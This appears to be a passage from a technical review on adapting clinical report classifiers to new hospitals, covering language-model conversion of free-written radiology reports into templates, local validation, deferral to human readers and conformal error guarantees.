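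The studies with the clearest gains used consistent labelling rules. Feder and colleagues trained on notes labelled under the same guidelines as the test collection, and Fan and colleagues used one set of rules for all six sites. To do the same, hospitals would have to agree on rules and relabel some of their old reports. They could limit this work by giving hedged statements their own category, as the Emory team did, so that each hospital can decide later whether to count them as present.

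Labelling takes a lot of expert time, even under one set of rules. Two annotators, each with more than ten years' experience, split the 8,428 reports from the seven Japanese hospitals, so only one of them read each report. Existing billing codes require less work, but they also follow local conventions, and Cox and colleagues note that some procedures, such as bone grafts for cleft patients, have no code of their own.

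## Converting free-written reports to a template before classification

A hospital can also keep the classifier unchanged and use a language model to rewrite each free-written report to fit the template from the classifier's training data. The classifier then labels the rewritten report. Unlike rephrasing notes for training, which happens once, this conversion has to work on every new report.

The hospital doesn't need access to the classifier's weights, so the method also works with vendor software. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) describes a general version of the method. A language model writes several variants of each text, the unchanged classifier labels them all, and a program combines the predictions.

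### From report B to report A

Converting the invented report B takes three steps:

1. **Choosing the template.** The language model identifies the report as a chest X-ray and picks the template with the headings LUNGS, PLEURA and HEART.
2. **Filling the fields.** It finds the text that belongs under each heading and rewrites it in the template's phrases. "There is air-space shadowing in the right lower lobe" becomes "Consolidation in the right lower lobe."
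3. **Classifying.** The classifier labels the converted report.

If everything goes well, the converted text is identical to report A. The second step can go wrong in several ways, though.

| Error | Converted text | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lost finding | PLEURA: No pneumothorax. | The classifier misses the effusion. |
| Misplaced finding | LUNGS: Consolidation in the right lower lobe. A little fluid on the left. | The classifier may miss the effusion, which its training reports always listed under PLEURA. |
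| Invented finding | PLEURA: Small left pleural effusion. Small pneumothorax. | The classifier raises a false alarm for pneumothorax. |

The first error is easy to make because report B mentions the fluid and the absence of air in the same sentence.

If a shorter report doesn't mention the heart, there is no text to put in the HEART field. "No cardiomegaly" would probably be right, but the report doesn't support it. Writing "not mentioned" is more faithful to the report, but that phrase never appears in the training data of a classifier trained on complete templates. The simplest solution is to label empty fields with a rule outside the classifier.

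The converter also has to change the vocabulary. If it only sorts sentences under headings, the LUNGS field will contain "air-space shadowing", and a classifier that depends on the word "consolidation" will still miss the finding. Replacing the phrase with "consolidation" means the converter does the interpretation that the classifier was supposed to do.

### Two million reports in Munich

In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) converted the entire report archive of a Munich university hospital. They wrote 150 templates using reports from the Charité hospital in Berlin. For each report, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a language model that hospitals can run on their own computers, chose the type of imaging, then the type of examination, then the specific template. At each step it could only pick from a list, which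 included options for rejecting the report. It filled in the template's fields in a separate call and wrote "not mentioned" where the report had no information.

Two radiologists determined the right templates for 914 randomly chosen reports. In the table, a "related" template has the same basic headings as the right one but may be meant for a different clinical question, such as a tumour instead of an embolism.

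| Reports | Number | Exactly the right templates | Right or related templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 914 | 74.4% | 82.3% |
| One body region | 766 | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| Several body regions | 148 | 29.7% | 54.1% |

Reports on several body regions made up 16% of the sample but 44% of the errors. Ordinary chest X-rays were much easier and got the right template in 209 of 215 cases. A hospital that wants to classify only head CTs needs only one template, so it can skip template selection if its records reliably identify those scans.

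Five trainee radiologists checked 920 converted reports against the originals and corrected the conversions field by field. This test included only reports that the trainees thought had a suitable template.

| | X-ray reports | CT reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports corrected | 513 | 407 |
| Fields left unchanged | 83.7% | 92.0% |
| Reports with every field unchanged | 7.6% | 25.6% |
| Reports with content the original didn't support | 1.0% | 1.5% |

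The trainees left 88.7% of the 24,638 fields unchanged. But X-ray reports averaged about 19 fields and CT reports about 36, so most reports needed at least one correction, and the average was about three. For the same reason, exact match is much lower than per-label accuracy.

These figures don't translate directly into labelling errors, and nobody ran a classifier on the converted reports to measure those. Some corrections may only have changed the wording, and the unchanged fields include those that correctly said "not mentioned". The trainees also started from the model's output, so they may have left in some errors they would have avoided by filling in the template themselves.

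A radiologist then identified the main error in the 100 reports that differed most from their corrected versions. The text was incomplete in 63, wrong or misplaced in 29, and invented in 4. The other 4 were unclassified. Puttkammer and colleagues argue that omissions are easier to manage than inventions because an empty field is visible, but "not mentioned" looks the same whether the radiologist or the language model left out the finding.

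They also suggest using the similarity between the converted report and its source to choose which reports people should review, because all 11 reports with unsupported content had low similarity scores. However, those scores measured similarity to the trainees' corrected version, which wouldn't exist in routine use. Similarity to the original free text may work less well.

The system produced output for 96.5% of 2.19 million reports. It processed 1,258 reports an hour on one graphics processor, a rate at which the full set takes about 70 days.

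### SRR-BERT

Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, used GPT-4 to restructure two American collections of free-written chest X-ray reports, sorting the findings under eight possible headings and turning the impression into a numbered list. They then trained SRR-BERT, a classifier with 55 labels, on about 1.2 million individual sentences from the restructured reports. One version also marks each finding as present, absent or uncertain. The training labels came from a majority vote of three GPT models.

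The team compared SRR-BERT with CheXbert, an older classifier that hadn't been trained on restructured text. They converted either SRR-BERT's 55 detailed labels or a set of 25 broader ones to CheXbert's 14. The table shows F1, weighted by how common each label was.

| Label conversion | Classifier | Restructured sentences | Whole original reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| From detailed labels | SRR-BERT | 0.84 | 0.58 |
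| From detailed labels | CheXbert | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| From broader labels | SRR-BERT | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| From broader labels | CheXbert | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower scores for the restructured sentences (0.80 and 0.83 for SRR-BERT), but the pattern is the same.

This is close to a test of a template-trained classifier on free-written reports, except that the structured text came from a language model instead of real templates. CheXbert hardly changed, but SRR-BERT lost 0.26 with the detailed labels, mostly because its recall fell from 0.82 to 0.48. Its precision fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

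A classifier that misses half the findings isn't robust, although Delbrouck and colleagues consider SRR-BERT robust because it can handle both kinds of input. It may miss findings because of the reports' length as much as their style. The training sentences averaged 1.18 labels each, so a whole report with several findings would differ from the training data even if it followed the template. Running SRR-BERT on single sentences from the original reports would have separated the effects of length and style.

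Five radiologists reviewed a sample of the restructured reports and changed 70% of the findings sections and 56% of the impressions, although most of the changes were small.

The prompt also required GPT-4 to leave out comparisons with earlier scans. This could prevent a classifier from labelling a resolved pneumothorax as present, but it could also remove a finding that the radiologist described only as unchanged. In one example, an "interval increase in opacity" compared with the previous scan became "increased opacity", which could also describe a single X-ray.

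### Smaller converters

A small language model can also do the conversion. In *Structuring Radiology Reports*, Moll, Fay and colleagues (2025) trained models with fewer than 300 million parameters on about 183,000 of these original reports and GPT-4's restructured versions. The best one took 3.1 seconds and cost $0.004 per report. A version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters took 38 seconds and cost $0.21, even on four processors.

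To measure quality, the team ran SRR-BERT on each model's output and on a version that radiologists had reviewed, then compared the labels. The small model's F1 was 79.1%, against 75.2% for the large Llama, which had received much less training on the task. This measure is more relevant to classification than similarity of wording, but it also penalises formatting, since a finding under "Lungs" instead of "Lungs and Airways" scored zero.

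That strictness makes sense if another program looks up fields by name. The small model always got the main section headings right, while a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters deviated from them in 5% of reports. Restricting the output to a fixed format, as in Munich, prevents these errors.

Moll and colleagues found that relevant findings were missing in fewer than 1% of cases, but their test reports came from the same two hospital collections as the training reports. A small converter trained on one hospital's free-written reports may work less well on another's, in which case the distribution shift would affect the converter instead of the classifier.

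### Rewritten notes and adverse drug events

The most direct comparison of original and rewritten text is in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (Katz, Dhankar and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 1,085 primary care notes from Manitoba, Canada, 355 of which described a harmful effect of a medicine. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote the notes under four standard headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician measures), assessment and plan. Its instructions were to expand abbreviations only when their meaning was clear and not to infer anything.

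The team tested four models on 217 notes from the same source. Three were trained separately on the original and rewritten notes. The fourth, FollowIR, is a language model that was given a prompt without training on the notes.

| Model | Trained on the notes | F1, original | F1, rewritten | AUROC, original | AUROC, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | yes | 59.8 | 69.5 | 0.792 | 0.846 |
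| BlueBERT | yes | 64.4 | 67.5 | 0.819 | 0.856 |
| GritLM with a small classifier | yes | 70.3 | 72.5 | 0.827 | 0.849 |
| FollowIR | no | 61.7 | 63.8 | 0.821 | 0.811 |

Rewriting raised every model's F1 by 2 to 10 points. However, the test set had only 71 positive notes, and the confidence intervals for original and rewritten notes overlap in every case.

The result also provides little evidence on whether rewriting notes helps an existing classifier that isn't retrained. The three models with the clearest gains had been retrained on rewritten notes. FollowIR was the only model left unchanged, and its AUROC fell slightly. None of the test notes came from another hospital or region.

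Rewriting raised the median note length from 107 to 403 tokens and the share of notes over the 512-token limit of BioBERT and BlueBERT from 0.8% to 26.4%. The program cut off the end of notes over the limit, where the assessment and plan are, so these two models might have gained more with shorter rewrites.

Katz and colleagues checked 12 rewritten notes and found no invented drugs, symptoms, dates or values. Because the sample was so small, up to about a fifth of all the rewritten notes could still contain an invented detail of this kind.

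### How conversion can hide doubt

Conversion can turn a hedged statement into a definite one. If the template offers only "consolidation" and "no consolidation", the converter has to choose one of them for the earlier example, "Early consolidation at the left base cannot be excluded." The classifier then receives an ordinary template phrase and may give it a probability near 0 or 1.

The prompt can help preserve uncertainty during conversion. The one used in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes an instruction to keep the certainty of each statement, so that a possible finding stays possible. The template also needs a place to record uncertainty, and the classifier has to recognise it, which makes the task harder. When SRR-BERT had to distinguish present, absent and uncertain findings, its macro-F1 for the detailed labels fell from 0.55 to 0.28, partly because each combination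 of finding and status had fewer examples.

Common checks can miss when a rewrite drops a report's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues compared the medical concepts in rephrased and original notes, counting omitted concepts as false negatives and added ones as false positives. By that measure, changing "possible consolidation" to "consolidation" wouldn't be an error, because the concept is the same.

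### When to ask for the labels directly

Conversion helps only if it prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose a classifier finds 97% of effusions in templated reports and 80% in free-written ones. If the converter preserves a share $c$ of the effusions in a form that the classifier handles as well as a real template, the classifier will find about $0.97c$ of them. Conversion then improves recall if

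$$0.97c > 0.80, \quad \text{or} \quad c > 0.82$$

At $c = 0.95$, recall would rise to 92%. But if the classifier already found 93% of effusions in free-written reports, the same converter would slightly lower its recall. Conversion therefore makes the most sense for a classifier that performs poorly on free-written reports.

The Manitoba study shows how errors accumulate when one model depends on another. A system for extracting pairs of drugs and side effects had an F1 of 0.455 on notes known to contain an adverse event. When a classifier had to find those notes first, F1 fell to 0.338, and 46% of the missed pairs were in notes the classifier had missed.

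A language model that can recognise "air-space shadowing" as consolidation can usually also determine whether consolidation is present. Asking it for labels directly removes the conversion step and requires it to generate much less text. The Munich system generated a median of 1,431 tokens per report, while a short list of labels needs only a few words.

How well this works depends on the model and the task. At Emory, GPT-4o did as well as the best trained model. In Manitoba, the untrained FollowIR scored about 9 points lower than the best classifier trained on original notes. The Manitoba task was harder because the annotators also counted adverse events that the clinician hadn't recognised.

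For a short, fixed list of labels, a hospital should try direct labelling first. Conversion is more attractive if the hospital also wants a searchable archive or expects to need labels it hasn't chosen yet. It also lets the hospital keep a classifier that gives probabilities, which a prompted model may not provide.

Those probabilities don't account for conversion errors. If the converter omits an effusion, the classifier will assign a high probability to there being none. The hospital therefore has to set its thresholds on converted reports, using labels that a person assigned by reading the originals.

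## Checking a classifier at a new hospital and deferring doubtful reports

A classifier's published scores describe its performance on other hospitals' reports, so a hospital that wants to use it has to measure the classifier's accuracy on its own reports. The hospital can also have the classifier pass doubtful reports to a human reader instead of labelling them, which is called deferral.

### Designing a local test

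The hospital starts by drawing recent reports at random, at most one per patient, since reports on the same patient tend to repeat each other. It should draw templated and free-written reports separately, because one type may be much less common. At Mainz in 2022, a simple random sample of 400 CT reports would have contained only about 52 templated ones.

Two readers label every report without seeing the classifier's output, because readers who start from its labels may fail to correct its errors. A third reader settles disagreements. All the readers need written rules for labeling hedged statements and findings that the report doesn't mention.

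Finally, the hospital runs the classifier at the thresholds it plans to use. For each style of report, it calculates exact match, the missed cases and false alarms for each label, AUROC and calibration. It can't test on reports it used to refit the thresholds or probabilities, because they would make the classifier look better than it is.

The templated reports serve as a rough control. If the classifier does well on them and badly on free-written ones, wording is a likely cause, although the two kinds of report may also come from different examinations. If it does badly on both, the cause could be a difference from the source hospital in patients, labelling rules or templates.

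### How many reports to label

If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn reports is fully correct, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an exact match of 0.85, checking 100 reports gives a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, and checking 400 gives about ±3.5, because halving the margin takes four times as many reports.

Recall for a single finding is much less certain, because it is calculated from only the reports that are positive for that finding. The table gives 95% intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the formula above.

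| Reports labelled | Exact match, if 85% are fully correct | Recall for a finding in 10% of reports, if the classifier finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77–91% | 60–98% |
| 400 | 81–88% | 77–96% |
| 1,600 | 83–87% | 84–94% |

Comparing performance on the two styles also takes more reports than measuring it on either one. With 200 reports of each style and an exact match near 0.85 for both, the margin of error for the difference is about ±7 points, so a 5-point loss on free-written reports could easily go undetected.

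### Rare findings and weights

A random sample usually contains too few cases of a rare finding to measure recall, so the hospital needs an enriched sample, which contains more of the likely positives than a random draw would. The hospital then weights each sampled report by the number of reports it represents.

Suppose a classifier flags 200 of a year's 10,000 reports for a rare finding. Readers check half of the flagged reports and one in twenty of the others.

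| Group | All reports | Reports checked | Weight | Positives among those checked | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 490 | 20 | 2 | 40 |

With weight $w_i$, correct label $y_i$ and classifier label $\hat{y}_i$ for each checked report, the estimated recall is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i\,\hat{y}_i}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i} = \frac{160}{160 + 40} = 0.80$$

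Without the weights, recall would seem to be 80 out of 82, or 98%. The weighted estimate of 40 missed cases comes from only two reports, so the true recall could be from about 50% to 97%. Checking more of the unflagged reports with scores just below the threshold would narrow this range if most of the missed cases have such scores.

Every report must have some chance of being selected. If the hospital enriches its sample with a keyword search for "pneumothorax", it will leave out reports that describe the finding in other words, the ones a template-trained classifier is most likely to miss. Diagnosis codes are a better source of likely positives because they don't depend on the report's wording.

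Weighting can change which model scores higher. At Emory, the classification head trained on real reports got 60 of the 81 reports with bleeding fully right, compared with 48 for the original Gemma. On the 19 reports without bleeding, Gemma got 18 right and the head got 15. If 80% of a hospital's head CT reports described no bleeding, the weighted exact match would be about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.78 for the head. Nineteen reports are too few to tell which model is better, but a hospital where most scans show no bleeding shouldn't use the unweighted scores to choose between them.

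### Deferral with two thresholds

A simple rule for deferral uses two thresholds, such as 0.2 and 0.8. The classifier marks a finding as absent if its probability is below the lower threshold and as present if it is above the upper one. If the probability of any finding falls in between, a person reads the report. In the invented example of report A, consolidation (0.90), pneumothorax (0.05) and cardiomegaly (0.18) fall outside this range, but pleural effusion (0.60) falls within it, so a person reads the report.

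The rule defers more reports when the classifier has more labels. If each label has a 2% chance of a score in the middle range, independently of the others, the rule defers about 8% of reports when there are four labels and 25% when there are 14.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human-centric Metric for Accelerating Pathology Reports Annotation*, tested this rule on pathology reports from an American teaching hospital. They trained BERT-based classifiers for five tasks and measured exact match on the reports the rule accepted. The table shows four of the tasks, and its last column is the plain average over labels.

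| Task | Reports deferred | Exact match, all reports | Exact match, accepted reports | Average recall, accepted reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main organ | 20.2% | 91.2% | 95.7% | 84.8% |
| Type of cancer | 1.9% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 79.7% |
| Primary cancer site | 2.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 83.7% |
| Metastatic disease | 1.8% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |

The team concluded that the rule could save 80% to 98% of the manual labelling while matching pathologists' accuracy. But it measured that accuracy by how often three pathologists agreed with each other, which doesn't show how often they were right.

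The last column shows a weakness of deferral. For type of cancer, 99.2% of the accepted reports were fully correct, but average recall was below 80%. The classifier therefore missed many of the rare types with high confidence, so the rule never sent those reports to a reader.

Deferral also creates unnecessary work. For the main organ, the published figures imply that about 73% of deferred reports already had fully correct labels.

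Ma and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest product of accuracy and the share of reports accepted. That product is the share of all reports that are both accepted and correct. Deferring a report cannot raise it, so the rule as published would always favour the narrowest middle range. A hospital would do better to decide what error rate it can tolerate among accepted reports and then defer as few reports as that rate allows.

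### Coverage and error

A classifier's coverage is the share of reports it labels without review. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* measured the trade-off between coverage and error on 5,000 notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. One policy deferred notes when the classifier's confidence was low. Another checked whether the note contained symptoms that fit the predicted category, and a third checked for language problems such as mixed scripts. The full system combined all three.

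| Policy | Coverage | Errors among accepted notes | Accepted notes with errors (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 28.5% | 1,425 |
| Confidence | 75.0% | 19.8% | 743 |
| Symptoms | 72.0% | 18.0% | 648 |
| Language | 70.0% | 16.4% | 574 |
| All three checks | 72.3% | 15.6% | 564 |

The full system deferred 27.7% of notes and left 60% fewer errors among those it accepted. Deferring the same share at random would have removed about 27.7% of the errors, so part of the reduction comes from accepting fewer notes. The full system also accepted more notes than the symptom or language policy alone, though it was supposed to defer any note that failed a check. The policies must have used different settings, so we can't tell from the table which check helped most.

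Deferred errors still need correcting. In the study's illustration, reviewers correct 70% of the errors they receive, which would leave about 822 errors in the 5,000 notes (16.4%), including those the reviewers miss.

A bigger problem is that the classifier's accuracy on these supposedly random notes was 71.5%, compared with 87.9% on the full test set. Chance can't explain such a large gap in a sample of 5,000, and no reason is given in the study. Even on the accepted notes, accuracy was only 84.4%, lower than on the full test set without deferral. The size of the benefit from deferral is therefore uncertain. All the notes also came from one hospital's collection and had a single label each.

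### Why confidence can miss a change of style

Deferring reports by confidence works only if the classifier's confidence is lower when it is wrong. A classifier trained on templated reports might give pneumothorax a probability near 1 for "The right pneumothorax seen on Tuesday has resolved", and consolidation a probability near 0 for a report that mentions only "air-space shadowing". Neither report would be deferred, because both scores indicate high confidence.

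*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two ways of detecting text that differs from the training data. The first treats low confidence in the classifier's top answer as a sign of unfamiliar text. The second is density-based, meaning that it estimates how typical a text is of the training data, whatever its label. It uses a language model trained on similar text to calculate perplexity, which is high when each word is hard to predict from the words before it:

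$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here, $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$.

The study separated changes in meaning, such as new topics, from changes in background, such as a different subject or style with the same labels. In this table, AUROC is the chance that a random new text looks less familiar than a random text of the original kind.

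| Original text | New text | What changed | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity | Change in classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on other topics | Meaning | 0.789 | 0.602 | – |
| Wikipedia, four categories | Wikipedia, other categories | Meaning | 0.888 | 0.754 | – |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 | +0.6 points |
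| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another source (RTE) | Background | 0.787 | 0.946 | −22.6 points |

Confidence did better than perplexity on both tests of changed meaning but worse on 11 of 12 tests of changed background. This makes sense because confidence depends mainly on the features the classifier uses to choose a label, while perplexity depends on every word.

In free-written reports, missing headings and a different word order are background changes, which perplexity should easily detect. But replacing "consolidation" with "air-space shadowing" changes the words that carry the label. The study also assumes that background features are unrelated to the label, which isn't true when headings or house style help predict a diagnosis.

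The study's closest parallel is a test on deliberately misleading sentence pairs. The classifier had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first. It didn't, but the two shared many words, so a classifier that relied on shared words would be confidently wrong. The classifier's confidence detected these pairs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.550, while perplexity reached 0.983.

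Even so, perplexity isn't a good rule for deferral. It flagged nearly all the business reviews, although the classifier was slightly more accurate on them than on film reviews. A hospital that deferred every report unlike the templates would send most of its free-written reports to human readers, including many that the classifier can label correctly.

Neither method reliably detected small changes. For familiar sentences with "and true is true" added, the AUROC was 0.617 for confidence and 0.424 for perplexity. Adding the phrase five times lowered perplexity's AUROC to 0.196, because repetitive text was easy for the language model to predict. Both methods could similarly miss a single unexpected "has resolved" in an otherwise ordinary report.

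Another density-based method measures how far a report's vector $h$ lies from the average vector of each class in the training data, allowing for the usual spread of the vectors. If class $c$ has the average $\mu_c$ and the classes share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the score is

$$U = \min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h - \mu_c)$$

Deferring doubtful reports does not require a second model. According to *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), density-based methods detect unfamiliar input well but only sometimes help decide which predictions to withhold. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes a similar pattern for images, where distance-based detection tends to work well when the context changes but poorly when the meaning changes.

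### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods set the threshold for deferral so that the error rate stays below a chosen target. They need a labelled calibration set, but they don't require the classifier's probabilities to be well calibrated.

Suppose the classifier accepts a report when its confidence is at least $t$. Let $\hat{R}(t)$ be the share of the $n$ calibration reports that it would accept and label wrongly. One method, conformal risk control, chooses the lowest $t$ that satisfies

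$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(t) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 100 calibration reports and a target $\alpha$ of 0.10, the classifier may accept at most nine of them with a wrong label. If new reports come from the same mix as the calibration reports, the chance of accepting the next one with a wrong label is at most 10%, averaged over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn.

A classifier can meet a target for its overall error rate and still exceed that rate on a particular finding or style of report. If 90% of a hospital's reports are templated with a 2% error rate, and 10% are free-written with a 30% error rate, the overall rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target.

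In Shrestha and Kim's study of drug labels, only 2.3% of all extractions were wrong, so a 5% error target allowed the system to accept everything, including extractions from the section on use in children, about a quarter of which were wrong. When they set a separate threshold for each section, the system rejected every extraction from the section on children.

On the free-written chest X-ray reports, the targets were much harder to meet.

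| Target error rate | GPT-4.1: rejected | GPT-4.1: errors among accepted | Llama 4 Maverick: rejected | Llama 4 Maverick: errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| 10% | 59.3% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| 15% | 41.7% | 15.1% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 15.1% |

Both models missed the 10% target. Shrestha and Kim chose the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration data, without the allowance for sample size in the formula above, so somewhat higher error rates aren't surprising. They also split individual extractions between the calibration and test sets, so the same report could contribute to both. Results on entirely new reports might be worse.

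With separate thresholds for each category and a 10% target, the system rejected every finding that either model had extracted as uncertain. This is reasonable for phrases such as "cannot be excluded", but a human would still need to read hedged reports.

### Guarantees at a new hospital

A conformal guarantee no longer holds when new reports differ from the calibration reports, because the error rate on the calibration reports doesn't predict the error rate on the new ones. Moving from templated to free-written reports is such a change, so a hospital needs its own calibration set.

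Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested what happens without one. Their system checks medical summaries written by a language model, so the results apply only indirectly to classifiers. It marks passages in the source document that the summary may have wrongly left out. They aimed to leave no more than 15% of the true omissions unmarked, averaged over documents.

One study set thresholds on each of five collections and applied them to the other four. The collections ranged from chest X-ray reports to doctor-patient conversations. The average share of unmarked omissions was at most 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and 15.5% in the other.

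This result is only partly reassuring because the thresholds were cautious to begin with. They left 2% to 10% of omissions unmarked on the collections used to set them. Thresholds set on the X-ray reports left 10.4% of omissions unmarked in the conversations, twice the 5.2% left by thresholds set on the conversations themselves. A system already close to its target would have missed it if its share of unmarked omissions had doubled.

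Document length mattered too. The system also marks unsupported statements in summaries, and aims to leave one unmarked in no more than 15% of summaries. On one hospital's discharge records, when thresholds set on short documents were applied to long ones, 17.5% of summaries contained an unmarked unsupported statement, compared with 12.7% when the same documents were split at random.

The guarantee also depends on who supplied the calibration labels, and in this study another language model did. In the 15 conversations that clinicians checked, the system left 3.3% of omissions unmarked according to that model's labels, but 6.7% and 21.0% according to those of the two clinicians. The sample is small, but the difference shows why a hospital should calibrate with labels that follow its own rules.

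Deferring parts of a document can take less work than deferring all of it. Bedi and colleagues found that to meet a target for unsupported statements, a system that could only accept or reject whole summaries would have rejected 28% to 84% of them. Meeting the same target by marking doubtful sentences required flagging 8% to 24% of sentences. A classifier could similarly defer one doubtful label to a reader, although the reader might still have to read most of a short report.

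### After the classifier is in use

Once the classifier is running, the hospital should keep checking a random sample of the reports the classifier accepts, because reviewers of deferred reports never see its confident errors. At an exact match of 0.85, checking fifty accepted reports a month gives a margin of error of about ±10 points, so one month's sample can reveal only a large drop. Combining three months of samples reduces the margin to about ±6 points.

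A hospital can watch for some warning signs without labeling reports, by tracking how often the classifier defers reports, how often it flags each finding, how long the reports are and how many have headings. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to label an extra sample, but it doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen.

The hospital then has to work out what changed. *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes* (Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, made by introducing known differences between sets of real clinical notes. It also presents SIReNs, a method that explains the difference between two sets by choosing representative notes from each. A radiologist could compare a few such notes from before and after a change instead of reading hundreds.

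SIReNs recovered obvious yes-or-no differences well but subtler ones poorly. For features that vary by degree, it fell well short of a method that had access to the right answer. It might help a hospital notice that a department has stopped using headings, but a slow increase in hedging would be harder to find. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) offer a broader set of interpretable methods for comparing datasets, including text datasets.
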